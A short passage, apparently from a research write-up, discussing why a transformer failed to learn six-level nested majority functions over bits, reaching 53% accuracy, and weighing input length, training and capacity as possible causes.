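At six levels, a shortage of layers can't fully explain the failure. The transformer trained on every group got 53% of the group majorities right, barely better than guessing. Two-thirds of these were majorities of just three neighboring bits, which the same design had learned easily in smaller inputs. The longer input may have been harder to learn from, or the network may have needed more training or more capacity of some other kind.
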